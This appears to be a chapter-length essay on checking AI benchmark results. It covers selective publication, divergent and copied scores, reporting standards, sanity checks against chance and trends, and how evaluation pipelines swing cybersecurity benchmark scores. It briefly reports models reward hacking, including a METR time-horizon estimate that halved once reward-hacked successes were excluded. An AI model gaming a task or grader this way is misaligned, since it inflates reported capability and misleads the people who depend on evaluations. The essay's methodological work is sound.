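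The last case is an unpublished negative result. Suppose another team gave the same model the same hacking tasks, saw it fail at nearly all of them, and never wrote this up. The result is just as relevant as if it had been published. Evaluators usually don't hear about such results, but one who does should take the result into account and say so, even though readers can't check it.

### What goes unpublished

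Selective publication distorts the record even if every published number is reported accurately. With a standard error of 1.9 points, the best of five runs of the same setup will be about 2.2 points above the model's true score on average. If a developer publishes only that run, an evaluator who measures the true score exactly will seem to have scored the model too low.

*GardenBench* points out that developers can also publish results only for the benchmarks on which their models do well. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) adds that they can choose which competitors to compare themselves with, and that they usually rescore those competitors themselves.

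Developers can even choose a different model for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, an evaluator with a flawless setup might still be unable to reproduce all of Llama 4's scores with any one model.

Developers have the opposite incentive for dangerous abilities, because a low score is good news for them. McCaslin and colleagues describe a practice of reporting only results from models with their safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Evaluators should therefore suspect that published scores are too high for abilities that help sell a model and too low for abilities that might delay its release.

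It is unclear how large these distortions are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, compared 9 benchmarks that leading developers had reported with 10 that they had not. If developers were reporting selectively or training for particular tests, their models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks. The difference wasn't statistically significant, which is somewhat reassuring, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The study also counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so it couldn't show whether individual developers leave out their own worst results.

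### The public record

*Evaluation Cards* gives an idea of how much earlier evidence an evaluator might find. It is a public website and database from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers. In June 2026 it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Ghosh and colleagues took the results from a community repository that draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions.

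The database contains 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Only one party has reported a result for 98.2% of them, so an evaluator could compare results from different parties for only about 900 pairs.

To see whether such results agree, Ghosh and colleagues compute a comparability signal. They group reports that share a model, a benchmark and a metric (the scoring rule, such as accuracy), and flag the group if

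(highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05.

They calculate this across the setups that one party has used, and again across parties, first averaging the setups of any party that used more than one. They flag any group that fails either check, and the website shows which recorded settings differ. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, the result is (98.9 − 84.7) / 100 = 0.142, well over the threshold.

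Of the 181 groups with scores from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) were over the threshold. The paper also reports that only 7.2% of the pairs with several parties diverge, or about 65 of the 900. This figure is presumably much lower because most of those pairs have no metric that two parties both used. The 51.9% is the better guide to how often comparable scores diverge, but it is based on very few comparisons. The rate probably also varies a lot between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models have results from two or more organisations, and only 6 are flagged for divergence between parties.

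Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the signal also does not account for chance. On a maths contest with 30 questions, two questions are worth 6.7 points. If answers change between runs as often as in the earlier worked example, two identical setups will be flagged about 45% of the time. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a gap of 4 points would almost certainly be real but would not be flagged. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow as more organisations report scores, even if none of them does anything wrong.

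Some of the disagreements may come from matching the wrong results. Ghosh and colleagues checked a sample of 200 benchmark names and found that their software had identified 77.4% correctly. Mistakenly merging two benchmarks creates false disagreements, while splitting one in two hides a second report of the same benchmark. The software was right 98.3% of the time for models, but one name can cover several models. The paper's example of divergence on MMLU-Pro is Llama 3.2, for which Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, so a 41-point gap would not be surprising if the two organisations had tested different ones.

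Finding out why results disagree is hard because the settings are usually missing. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one of the fields that Ghosh and colleagues consider the minimum for rerunning a test. For ordinary benchmarks, the minimum is just the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum output length. For agents, it also includes the software that runs the agent, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and the last two are always missing. Some of these settings may be public in places that the database doesn't collect from.

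On 180 pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, the developers' entries had on average none of the basic fields filled in, while the third parties' entries had 16.6%. The EvalEval Coalition's guide to the website advises policymakers to treat a company's benchmark score as a claim rather than an audited fact. For agent benchmarks, the developer's score is sometimes the only one available, since 15.1% of the reporting comes from the developer alone, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

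The paper also gives a median score of 10.7% for how completely the record documents each benchmark, but this figure is less useful because it mostly reflects missing descriptive cards. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card in the database so far. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card score 93% on completeness, compared with 11% for those without one.

### Copied scores

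Release reports often contain scores for competing models, but these aren't always new measurements. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. Only 8 of the teams had rerun all the comparison models under one setup, while 22 had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. According to the paper's appendix, the remaining 10 reports don't make clear where every comparison score came from, including the report for DeepSeek V4, the model family that CAISI tested. Eight of the 40 reports included a third-party evaluation, and only the Mistral 7B report had both that and a full rerun.

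Reports sometimes copy scores from one another, so one measurement can look like several. If three reports give the same score of 71.3% for a model, an evaluator should trace the score to its origin before counting it as three results.

Two language models coded the reports for Türkoğlu, and a third settled their disagreements. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted exist, but no human has checked the coding yet. On the three questions above, the two coders agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.73 and 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), though they may sometimes have agreed because they made the same mistakes. The sample also leaves out 80 of the 171 model designs that Türkoğlu started with, because their documentation links to no paper. Those are the least documented models, so the results would probably be worse if they were included.

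### What reports should disclose

STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, would make many of these problems easier to handle. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results on chemical and biological misuse. Developers should identify the exact version they tested and, if they released a different one, estimate the difference in capability. If they ran only some of the questions, they should explain how they chose them. They should also justify any departure from the scoring that the test's designers recommend, describe the elicitation, and report the number of runs and the uncertainty. Developers can keep dangerous details out of the public report if an independent body sees them and confirms that it has.

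STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this. It isn't much of a drawback when comparing results, because an evaluator can work with a flawed result as long as the flaws are visible.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. All three reports entirely missed the same seven criteria, including the one on elicitation. OpenAI's description of its best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, and Google DeepMind's did so for 5 of 19.

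OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers agents in more detail. It asks evaluators to state whether they are comparing systems, estimating the most a system can do, or testing safeguards. It also asks them to describe the tasks, the system tested, including its tools and surrounding software, the budget, and how they drew out the system's performance. They should also explain how they checked for problems such as refusals, contamination and reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring.

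OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, first estimated it at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified the successes that came from reward hacking. Anyone comparing a new model with GPT-5.4 has to know which figure they are using and treat reward hacking the same way for both models.

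OpenAI has a stake in these recommendations because the evaluators test its models. It asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests Codex's open-source version as a possible shared setup for comparing different companies' models. The baseline request is reasonable, since many users will work with OpenAI's models through Codex. But as a shared setup, Codex might favour OpenAI's models, because it was built for them.

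STREAM covers confidence intervals, but OpenAI's list doesn't. A developer could follow both lists completely without naming the evaluations it ran but left out of the report, so it could publish only its best results.

### Fixing the search in advance

Evaluators can't do much about what others leave out, but they can avoid being selective themselves. They should decide how to search for earlier results before they see their own, for the same reason they should fix the equivalence margin beforehand. Otherwise they can too easily stop searching once they find a score that agrees with theirs.

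For GPT-5 on MATH-500, an evaluator might plan to search OpenAI's own reports, *Evaluation Cards* and the publications of government institutes up to a certain date. The evaluator could accept only results that identify the model version and how much reasoning the model was allowed, and should decide in advance which score to use if one organisation reports several. The evaluator then compares the new result with every score that qualifies, and lists the scores that didn't qualify and why. Readers would see both the 84.7% and the 98.9%, regardless of which was closer to the new result.

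Türkoğlu's study is a good example of how to report a search. He took his list of 171 model designs from a dated version of a public software library, recorded why each linked paper was or wasn't eligible, and drew 40 of the 64 eligible papers at random with a published seed. He also wrote the coding rules before anyone read the reports. Ghosh and colleagues registered a plan in advance for the literature review behind their database, then narrowed 748 papers to 52. An evaluator who only wants to check one score doesn't need anything this elaborate, and half a page is usually enough to report the search.

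The plan should include asking the developer and other evaluators for unpublished results, and the report should state who was asked and who replied. The plan should also say what to do if the search finds nothing, which will happen often because 98.2% of pairs have a single source. The evaluator could first use the previous model's score on the same benchmark, then scores from models of similar ability, and then related tests, allowing for a larger d at each step. The report should also say when the search found nothing, because readers will otherwise assume that somebody has checked the result.

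## Checking a result against what is already known

An evaluator who finds no earlier score for a model can still check a new score against other knowledge. Some of this knowledge sets hard constraints, which a correct measurement can't break no matter how capable the model is. If a result breaks one, somebody has made a mistake, either in the measurement or in working out the constraint. Other knowledge, such as human performance, trends and forecasts, only gives the evaluator expectations, and a result that differs from them may mean that the expectations were wrong.

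### Hard constraints

Dates are the easiest constraint to check. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that it listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorised a certain paper. The model came out in October 2025 and the paper in December, so the model can't have seen the paper in training unless a draft was public earlier. The reader also found it suspicious that Haiku, a small model, had supposedly memorised something that the far stronger Fable hadn't. That suspicion is reasonable but doesn't prove an error, because two models can have different training data.

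A score can also be checked against random guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average, and with 198 questions a guesser will score between about 19% and 31% in 95% of runs. A score of 10% is well below that range, usually because the scoring program failed to recognise many of the answers or the model refused to give them.

Errors in the answer key limit how high an accurate model can score. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. Coding benchmarks have the same problem when their tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as reasons for abandoning that benchmark.

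Evaluators rarely know the answer key's exact error rate, so the ceiling is uncertain too. If experts check 100 random questions and find 5 wrong answers in the key, the true rate could be from about 2 to 11%, which puts the ceiling between 89 and 98%. A score of 96% fits within that range, but a score of 99% is cause for alarm because the model is probably giving some of the same wrong answers as the key. It may have learned them from a leaked copy of the test, or it may share a common misconception with whoever wrote the key.

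### A score below chance

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research. The benchmark has 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model gets a point for each pair in which it prefers the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers. The lowest score was about 41%, which Baig and colleagues describe as no better than chance.

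They are right that 41% isn't clearly better than chance, but neither is 60%. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs. The true range is probably wider, because one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so the pairs aren't fully independent.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, newer models seem to score lower on TASTE than older ones, especially OpenAI's models, with scores eventually falling below chance.

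A score below chance needs an explanation because a model with no idea of the answers should get about half of them right. There are several candidates:

- **Bad luck.** On the original 92 pairs, a guesser gets 36 or fewer right (39%) about 2% of the time. If 20 models were all guessing, there would be a 38% chance that at least one scored that low. Luck is a poor explanation for a decline that continues over several releases, though.
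- **Reversed answers.** If the scoring program mixes up the two proposals, a true score of 60% becomes 40%. An evaluator can test for this by adding a few pairs in which one proposal is nonsense.
- **The removal of the shortcut.** Suppose models tend to prefer the longer proposal, and so do researchers. If an evaluator keeps only the pairs where researchers preferred the shorter one, models with this habit will score below chance because of how the evaluator chose the pairs.
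- **Real disagreement.** The models may have consistent preferences that differ from the researchers'. Zvi suggests that the scores could reflect a different research philosophy, since the "right" answers are only opinions.

The original results contain a hint of real disagreement. Fable 5 got 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same prompt, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A model that does this would be consistently wrong on some pairs rather than guessing on them.

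If a model reliably scores below 50% on a test with two options, its answers contain information about the labels, since reversing the answers would give a score above 50%. So the model isn't choosing between research proposals at random. To find out whether its judgments are poor, an evaluator could ask new researchers to judge the pairs on which the models agree with each other but not with the label.

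### Human baselines

People often treat human performance as a ceiling, but it rarely is one. Even on TASTE, where the answers are human opinions, a model could legitimately score more than 77%. Suppose that each researcher, including those who set the labels, independently matches the majority view with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this equal to 0.77 gives q ≈ 0.87, so a model that always chose the majority view would score about 87%. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because Baig and colleagues kept only labels from researchers who felt strongly confident. A score of 85% would be impressive but possible, while 99% would suggest that the labels had leaked.

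The 77% also describes researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs before setting the labels, whereas the models had no such discussion. When a commenter raised this on LessWrong, one of the people behind *TASTE* agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, although that was measured before filtering left the 92 pairs.

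Models already beat experts in other tests of research judgement. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models 8 open-ended research problems and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to reach the same score as a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The baseline was demanding because Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best attempt on each problem. This result doesn't contradict TASTE, because a model in TasteVal can learn from the results of its experiments, while in TASTE it has to predict what researchers will prefer.

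ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, had thought that even when a model solved one of the interactive puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, it might need many more actions than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra matched and surpassed human efficiency. A score above the human baseline is therefore not by itself a sign of error.

Human results are useful for showing what scores are possible. If experts score 95% on a test without seeing the answer key, most of the key must be right, and a strong model that scores 40% has probably run into a problem with the setup.

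### Trends and forecasts

An evaluator can use a trend to predict a new model's score, but the prediction depends heavily on the period and measure used. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the time horizons of the most recent models doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. An evaluator who used the old trend to judge a model one year newer would have expected about a third of the time horizon that the new trend predicts, and might have spent days looking for a fault that wasn't there.

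Different tests can also show different trends over the same period. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that progress sped up on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on that kind of task. If so, an evaluator testing a model with few attempts and no tools shouldn't expect the results to follow a trend from agent benchmarks.

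Indices that combine many benchmarks into one scale depend less on any single test, but they can still disagree. Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but is three points behind it on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. An evaluator who expects a new model to match the best one should note which index that expectation comes from.

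Scaling laws are also expectations rather than hard constraints. They describe how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as developers use more computing power and data. Researchers fitted these laws to earlier models, so a model trained with better methods can do better than they predict. In November 2026, OpenAI published the record of its own models' improvement and suggested using such figures to pace AI development, Zvi reports in *AI #196*. If other developers publish theirs too, as OpenAI has asked, evaluators will have more recent trends to check results against.

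Forecasts combine trends with human judgement, and evaluators can decide how much weight to give them by checking how accurate past forecasts were. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, the median forecast for the best score was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the forecast was 20 points too low. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called this fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but it later corrected the result to 72.6%, so the forecast was nearly 13 points too low.

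People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, anyone could have answered "0 to 100%" to be safe, but the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half of them could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

### Predicting a score from other benchmarks

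An evaluator who knows a model's scores on other benchmarks can use them to predict the new one. Suppose earlier models average 70% on benchmark A and 60% on benchmark B, with standard deviations of 10 and 15 points and a correlation of 0.9. A new model scores 85% on A, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Its predicted score on B is

60 + 0.9 × 1.5 × 15 ≈ 80%,

with a typical error of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 6.5 points. The 95% range is about 67 to 93%. This assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones, which is least safe for the strongest models because the evaluator has few comparable ones to learn from.

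More elaborate methods predict scores using many benchmarks at once. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compares one such method, BenchPress, with language models making the same predictions. The language model gets the target model's known scores and the results of five similar models, with either the real names of the models and benchmarks or only labels such as "Benchmark A". Hiding the names is a useful precaution because a language model that recognises them may repeat the published score from memory. An evaluator who then compares a new result with the "prediction" is really comparing it with that published score.

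If nobody has run a benchmark yet, any prediction of its scores has to be based on its description. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had received in published papers. They wrote a description of each test, without its name or any results, and asked other models to predict the score. On papers from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 points for guessing the overall average every time. Seven PhD students who made 20 predictions each were off by an average of 19.6 points, slightly better than the 21.7 points for guessing the average on that set.

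An average error of 14.8 points is too large to catch most faults. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% range is about 36 points either way, so a predicted score of 60% is compatible with an actual score anywhere from 24% to 96%. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of a benchmark a model would score lower on, especially when the scores were far apart. If a model does much better on the part that looks harder, an evaluator should at least read some of its answers.

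### Writing down an expected range

Evaluators should write down the range they expect before they run the test, just as they fix the equivalence margin in advance.

Suppose an evaluator is about to give a new model a test of 198 four-option questions. The previous model scored 80%. On similar tests, the developer's new models have usually scored about 6 points higher than the old ones, but the improvement varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. Each run has a standard error of 1.9 points, as in the earlier worked example. The expected score is 86%, and the 95% range is

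86 ± 1.96 × √(1.9² + 1.9² + 4²) ≈ 86 ± 9,

or 77 to 95%. The evaluator then adds the hard constraints and decides what to do about each result.

| Result | What the evaluator will do |
|---|---|
| Below 19% | Look for unrecognised answers or refusals, because guessing would do better |
| 19 to 77% | Check the model version, the prompt and the output limit, then rerun |
| 77 to 95% | Do the routine checks and report the score |
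| Above 95% | Look for leaked answers and compare the model's mistakes with known errors in the key |

A result inside the range can still be wrong. If a fault takes 5 points off the model's score, the result will fall below 77% only about 18% of the time. Checking against the range catches large faults, but finding small ones requires a like-for-like comparison.

Evaluators can also keep their old ranges and count how often the results fell outside them. With 95% ranges, about 1 result in 20 should fall outside. If 5 in 20 do, as Carlini's findings suggest might happen, the ranges need to be wider.

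### How much to believe a surprising score

An evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to combine an expectation with a surprising result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is a real jump in ability. If it is, it has a 90% chance of getting a certain very high score. If it isn't, a fault in the setup will still produce a score that high 5% of the time.

Imagine 1,000 evaluations like this. In 100 of them the jump is real, and 90 of those give the high score. In the other 900 there is no jump, but 45 give the high score anyway. So 90 of the 135 high scores come from real jumps, and the probability that a high score is real is

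(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67.

The evaluator now runs a check that catches 80% of faults and never raises a false alarm. It flags 36 of the 45 false results and none of the 90 real ones. If the check finds nothing, the probability that the result is real rises to 90 / 99, or about 0.91.

The answer depends a lot on how likely the jump seemed at the start:

| Chance of a real jump beforehand | After the high score | After a clean check |
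|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 30% | 89% | 97% |

Two evaluators who see the same score and the same clean check can therefore still reasonably disagree about whether the jump is real. The table at least lets them see whether they disagree about the model or about the setup.

A second check that can catch 80% of the remaining faults would raise the 91% to 98% if it found none. But it adds nothing if it only looks for the same faults as the first check, as commonly happens when someone reruns the same code.

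Finding a fault doesn't rule out a jump. The example treats the two as alternatives to keep the arithmetic simple, but a model can be much better than its predecessor and also benefit from a leaked answer key. To find out whether there was also a jump, the evaluator has to fix the fault and run the test again.

### Do surprising results need more scrutiny?

The argument for checking surprising results more carefully has four steps:

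1. Any setup may contain a fault that produces a wrong score.
2. Faults can produce scores that no one expects from the model.
3. Correct scores are seldom surprising if the evaluator's expectations are any good.
4. So a larger share of surprising scores than of ordinary ones will be wrong, and an hour of checking will find more errors among them.

The obvious objection is that expectations about AI have often been poor. Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. More recently, the UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 could break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If evaluators continue to expect too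 little, they will treat real progress as a probable mistake.

Experts haven't always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the predictions about right overall. But recent underestimates are large enough that evaluators should change how they set their expectations. In the Bayesian example, someone who raises their prior probability of a real jump from 10% to 30% should be 89% confident in the high score before doing any checks. That still leaves an 11% chance of a mistake, which is too high if a developer is about to choose its safeguards based on the score.

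The objection also applies only to surprisingly high scores. If a new model scores much lower than its predecessor, the result is still suspicious, because developers seldom release weaker models as upgrades and many common evaluation faults, such as cutting off long answers, lower the score.

A result can hold up under extra scrutiny. The Zero Energy result holds up well, partly because the institute also tested older models. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the network had contained an easy accidental shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have found it.

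If evaluators check only surprising results, they miss errors that happen to match expectations, and new scores drift towards published ones. They can limit this by running quick checks, such as reading a sample of the model's answers, on every result and saving more demanding checks for surprises.

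## The same test with different scores

Two teams can run the same model on the same benchmark and get scores tens of points apart. Chance explains gaps of a few points, like the one in the worked example with 198 questions. Larger gaps usually come from the evaluation pipeline, because teams using the same benchmark may word the prompt differently, allow different answer lengths or use different programs to find the answer in the model's text. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face struggling to reproduce published results.

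The most detailed evidence is a September 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They took eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ran them on ten models. Two of the models were proprietary, four were general open-weight models, and four were models that developers had trained for cybersecurity. They write the score of a model m as

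score = A(E(I(m, P(D)))).

From the inside out, D is the set of questions, P turns each question into a prompt, I runs the model on the prompts, E finds and scores the answers, and A combines the scores into one number.

For each benchmark, Berriche and colleagues reconstructed both the documented pipeline and the one the released code runs, and noted the differences. Where they could, they then changed one setting at a time. For the later stages, they only had to rescore stored answers, which isolates the setting's effect exactly. Changing the prompt or length limit meant generating new answers, and they didn't measure how much those answers vary from run to run. Where they couldn't isolate a setting, they compared the affected model with the others, which is weaker evidence.

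They found 15 failure modes, meaning recurring features of a procedure that change scores even when the model stays the same. Every benchmark had at least two. The table shows some of the largest effects.

| What differed | Model and benchmark | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whether output stops at the first line break | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 0.0% or 85.9% |
| Limit of 5 or 16 tokens | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 0.3% or 81.4% |
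| Match the whole output or only its start | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 0.3% or 80.0% |
| Leave out unreadable answers or count them as wrong | Gemma-4, CTI-Bench | 100.0% or 0.2% |
| Read the model's probabilities or its written answer | Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | 86.6% or 45.7% |

These are the worst cases. Across the affected models, the median effect was 1.3 points for switching between extraction rules and 2.8 points for switching between probabilities and written answers. Most changes barely affect most models' scores, which is one reason the faults persist. An evaluator who tests a pipeline on two or three models may never try one that it scores incorrectly.

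### Questions and prompts

Two teams that name the same benchmark may not have used the same questions. The SecBench paper reports 47,910 questions, but its team has released only 3,000, so nobody outside the team can rerun the full set. Berriche and colleagues used only the 661 released questions that are multiple-choice and in English.

Answer keys can also differ if one team corrects them and another doesn't. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 answers as suspicious because most models disagreed with the key. An automated check of 998 of them confirmed 238 errors, or 23.8%. Because the check covered only suspicious answers, this isn't the benchmarks' overall error rate. Disagreement with most models is a poor way to judge the key, since the key was right in about two thirds of the cases checked.

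A prompt can lower scores even if its meaning is obvious to a person. CyberMetric's prompt shows the required format with a literal placeholder, "ANSWER: X". Four of the ten models mishandled it. Two returned mostly empty outputs, Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and Primus-Merged continued writing instructions. One of the four, Foundation-Sec, scored 1.0%, while the median for the unaffected models was 91.9%. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

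SecEval's general instruction is to select the correct answers, but the wording of some questions suggests there is only one. On the 927 questions with several correct answers, the eight models with readable output gave a single letter between 10% and 33% of the time. They got no credit for those responses, even if the letter was one of the correct ones.

### Model settings

The largest effect of a model setting came from a stop sequence, a string of characters at which the software cuts off the model's output. The released code for RedSage-Bench cuts off the output at the first line break, which works for a model that immediately answers "B". Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and its reasoning contains line breaks. It scored 0.0% because the software cut it off before it answered any question.

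Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough tokens to finish, and deleted its reasoning before looking for the answer. The score rose to 85.9%. They made these three changes together, though they present the rise as the effect of a single pipeline choice. The released code also limits answers to 100 tokens, so removing the stop sequence alone might have raised the score much less.

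SecEval limits answers to five tokens. The service used to run GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests and returned error messages. The scoring program searched those messages for answer letters and found the right one often enough for GPT-5.4 to score 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

Scores of 0.0% and 0.3% on multiple-choice questions are easy to catch because random guessing would do better, but partial failures are harder to notice. The CyberMetric paper specifies fairly high randomness, but the released code leaves the setting at its default, which in effect makes the model always choose the most likely next token. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with the released settings and 57.2% with the paper's. Switching to the paper's settings changed the results on 274 of the 500 questions, with 237 answers becoming right and 37 becoming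 wrong.

After Berriche and colleagues had fixed the other problems too, no model scored below 85.2% on CyberMetric. Even the higher of Primus-Merged's two scores, 57.2%, was therefore at least 28 points too low as a measure of the model's knowledge. An evaluator who saw only that score would probably accept it, since Primus-Merged is a small model.

### Finding and scoring the answer

RedSage-Bench has three scoring rules, and its creators don't say which is official. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the start had to match, presumably because it gave the right letter and then kept writing.

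Evaluators also have to decide how to count answers their program can't read. In one CTI-Bench task, the model has to match a software vulnerability to the type of weakness that caused it. The program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The original rule divides correct answers by readable ones, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 answers would give 0.2%. Neither figure is useful for judging its ability. With a more flexible way of reading the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

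Crashed runs cause a similar problem in agent evaluations. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 20, and never finishes the other 20 because the test software broke. Its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examines how 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluation handle failed or skipped runs. None reports the number of these runs next to the score. Most drop them without showing a count, while some include them in the score.

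Masters and colleagues also rescored stored outputs, so the model's behavior was the same under each scoring method. The largest change was on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, which tests tool use, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the grader changed.

The rule for partial credit can matter almost as much. In a CTI-Bench task, models have to name the hacking group behind an attack. Qwen3.6 scored 32% when only the right group counted and 62% when related groups earned credit.

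With multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can also skip the written answer and count the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice. On RedSage-Bench, this raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% but lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. Qwen3.6 therefore scores 40 points higher than Gemma-4 with written answers but 27 points lower with option probabilities. Berriche and colleagues don't think either method is always preferable, and I see no way to choose between them without knowing what the score is for.

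Mistakes at these stages carry over when someone combines or compares scores. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the pipelines, Gemma-4 scored slightly higher on SecEval (78.3%) than on the CTI-Bench task (70.9%). Its earlier scores were 9.5% on SecEval and 100.0% on the CTI-Bench task, which made it look as if it knew hardly anything about the first subject and everything about the second.

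### What standardising did to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues built a common setup that fixes nine settings, including the prompt format, the length limit and the scoring rule, wherever a benchmark allows it. They did not change the questions or the answer keys. Under this setup, nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

"At least one" is a lenient criterion, since each model was ranked on eight benchmarks. But across all 80 combinations of model and benchmark, the rank changed by three or more places in 35. Gemma-4 alone accounts for eight of those. It rose on every benchmark, pushing each model it overtook down a place, so some of the small drops are due only to its rise.

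On the 100 computer security questions from MMLU, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, and all four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. When Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so sampling error in the questions doesn't explain the larger shifts.

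The scores also moved closer together. On CyberMetric they ranged from 1.0% to 96.8% with the original pipeline and from 85.2% to 96.2% with the common one. Most of the original spread came from how well each model suited the pipeline rather than from differences in knowledge.

### Why no setup is the standard one

A common setup makes scores comparable, but somebody has to choose it. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings on each of eight benchmarks, 72 in total. The documentation left 36 undefined and conflicted with the released code on another 8. Two careful teams working from the documentation alone would have to guess at 61% of the settings, and they would guess differently.

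The gaps also limit what the audit can show. SecBench's creators released no prompt, model settings or scoring program, so Berriche and colleagues had to reconstruct the "original" pipeline. The rank changes on SecBench therefore come from comparing two setups that the same team built.

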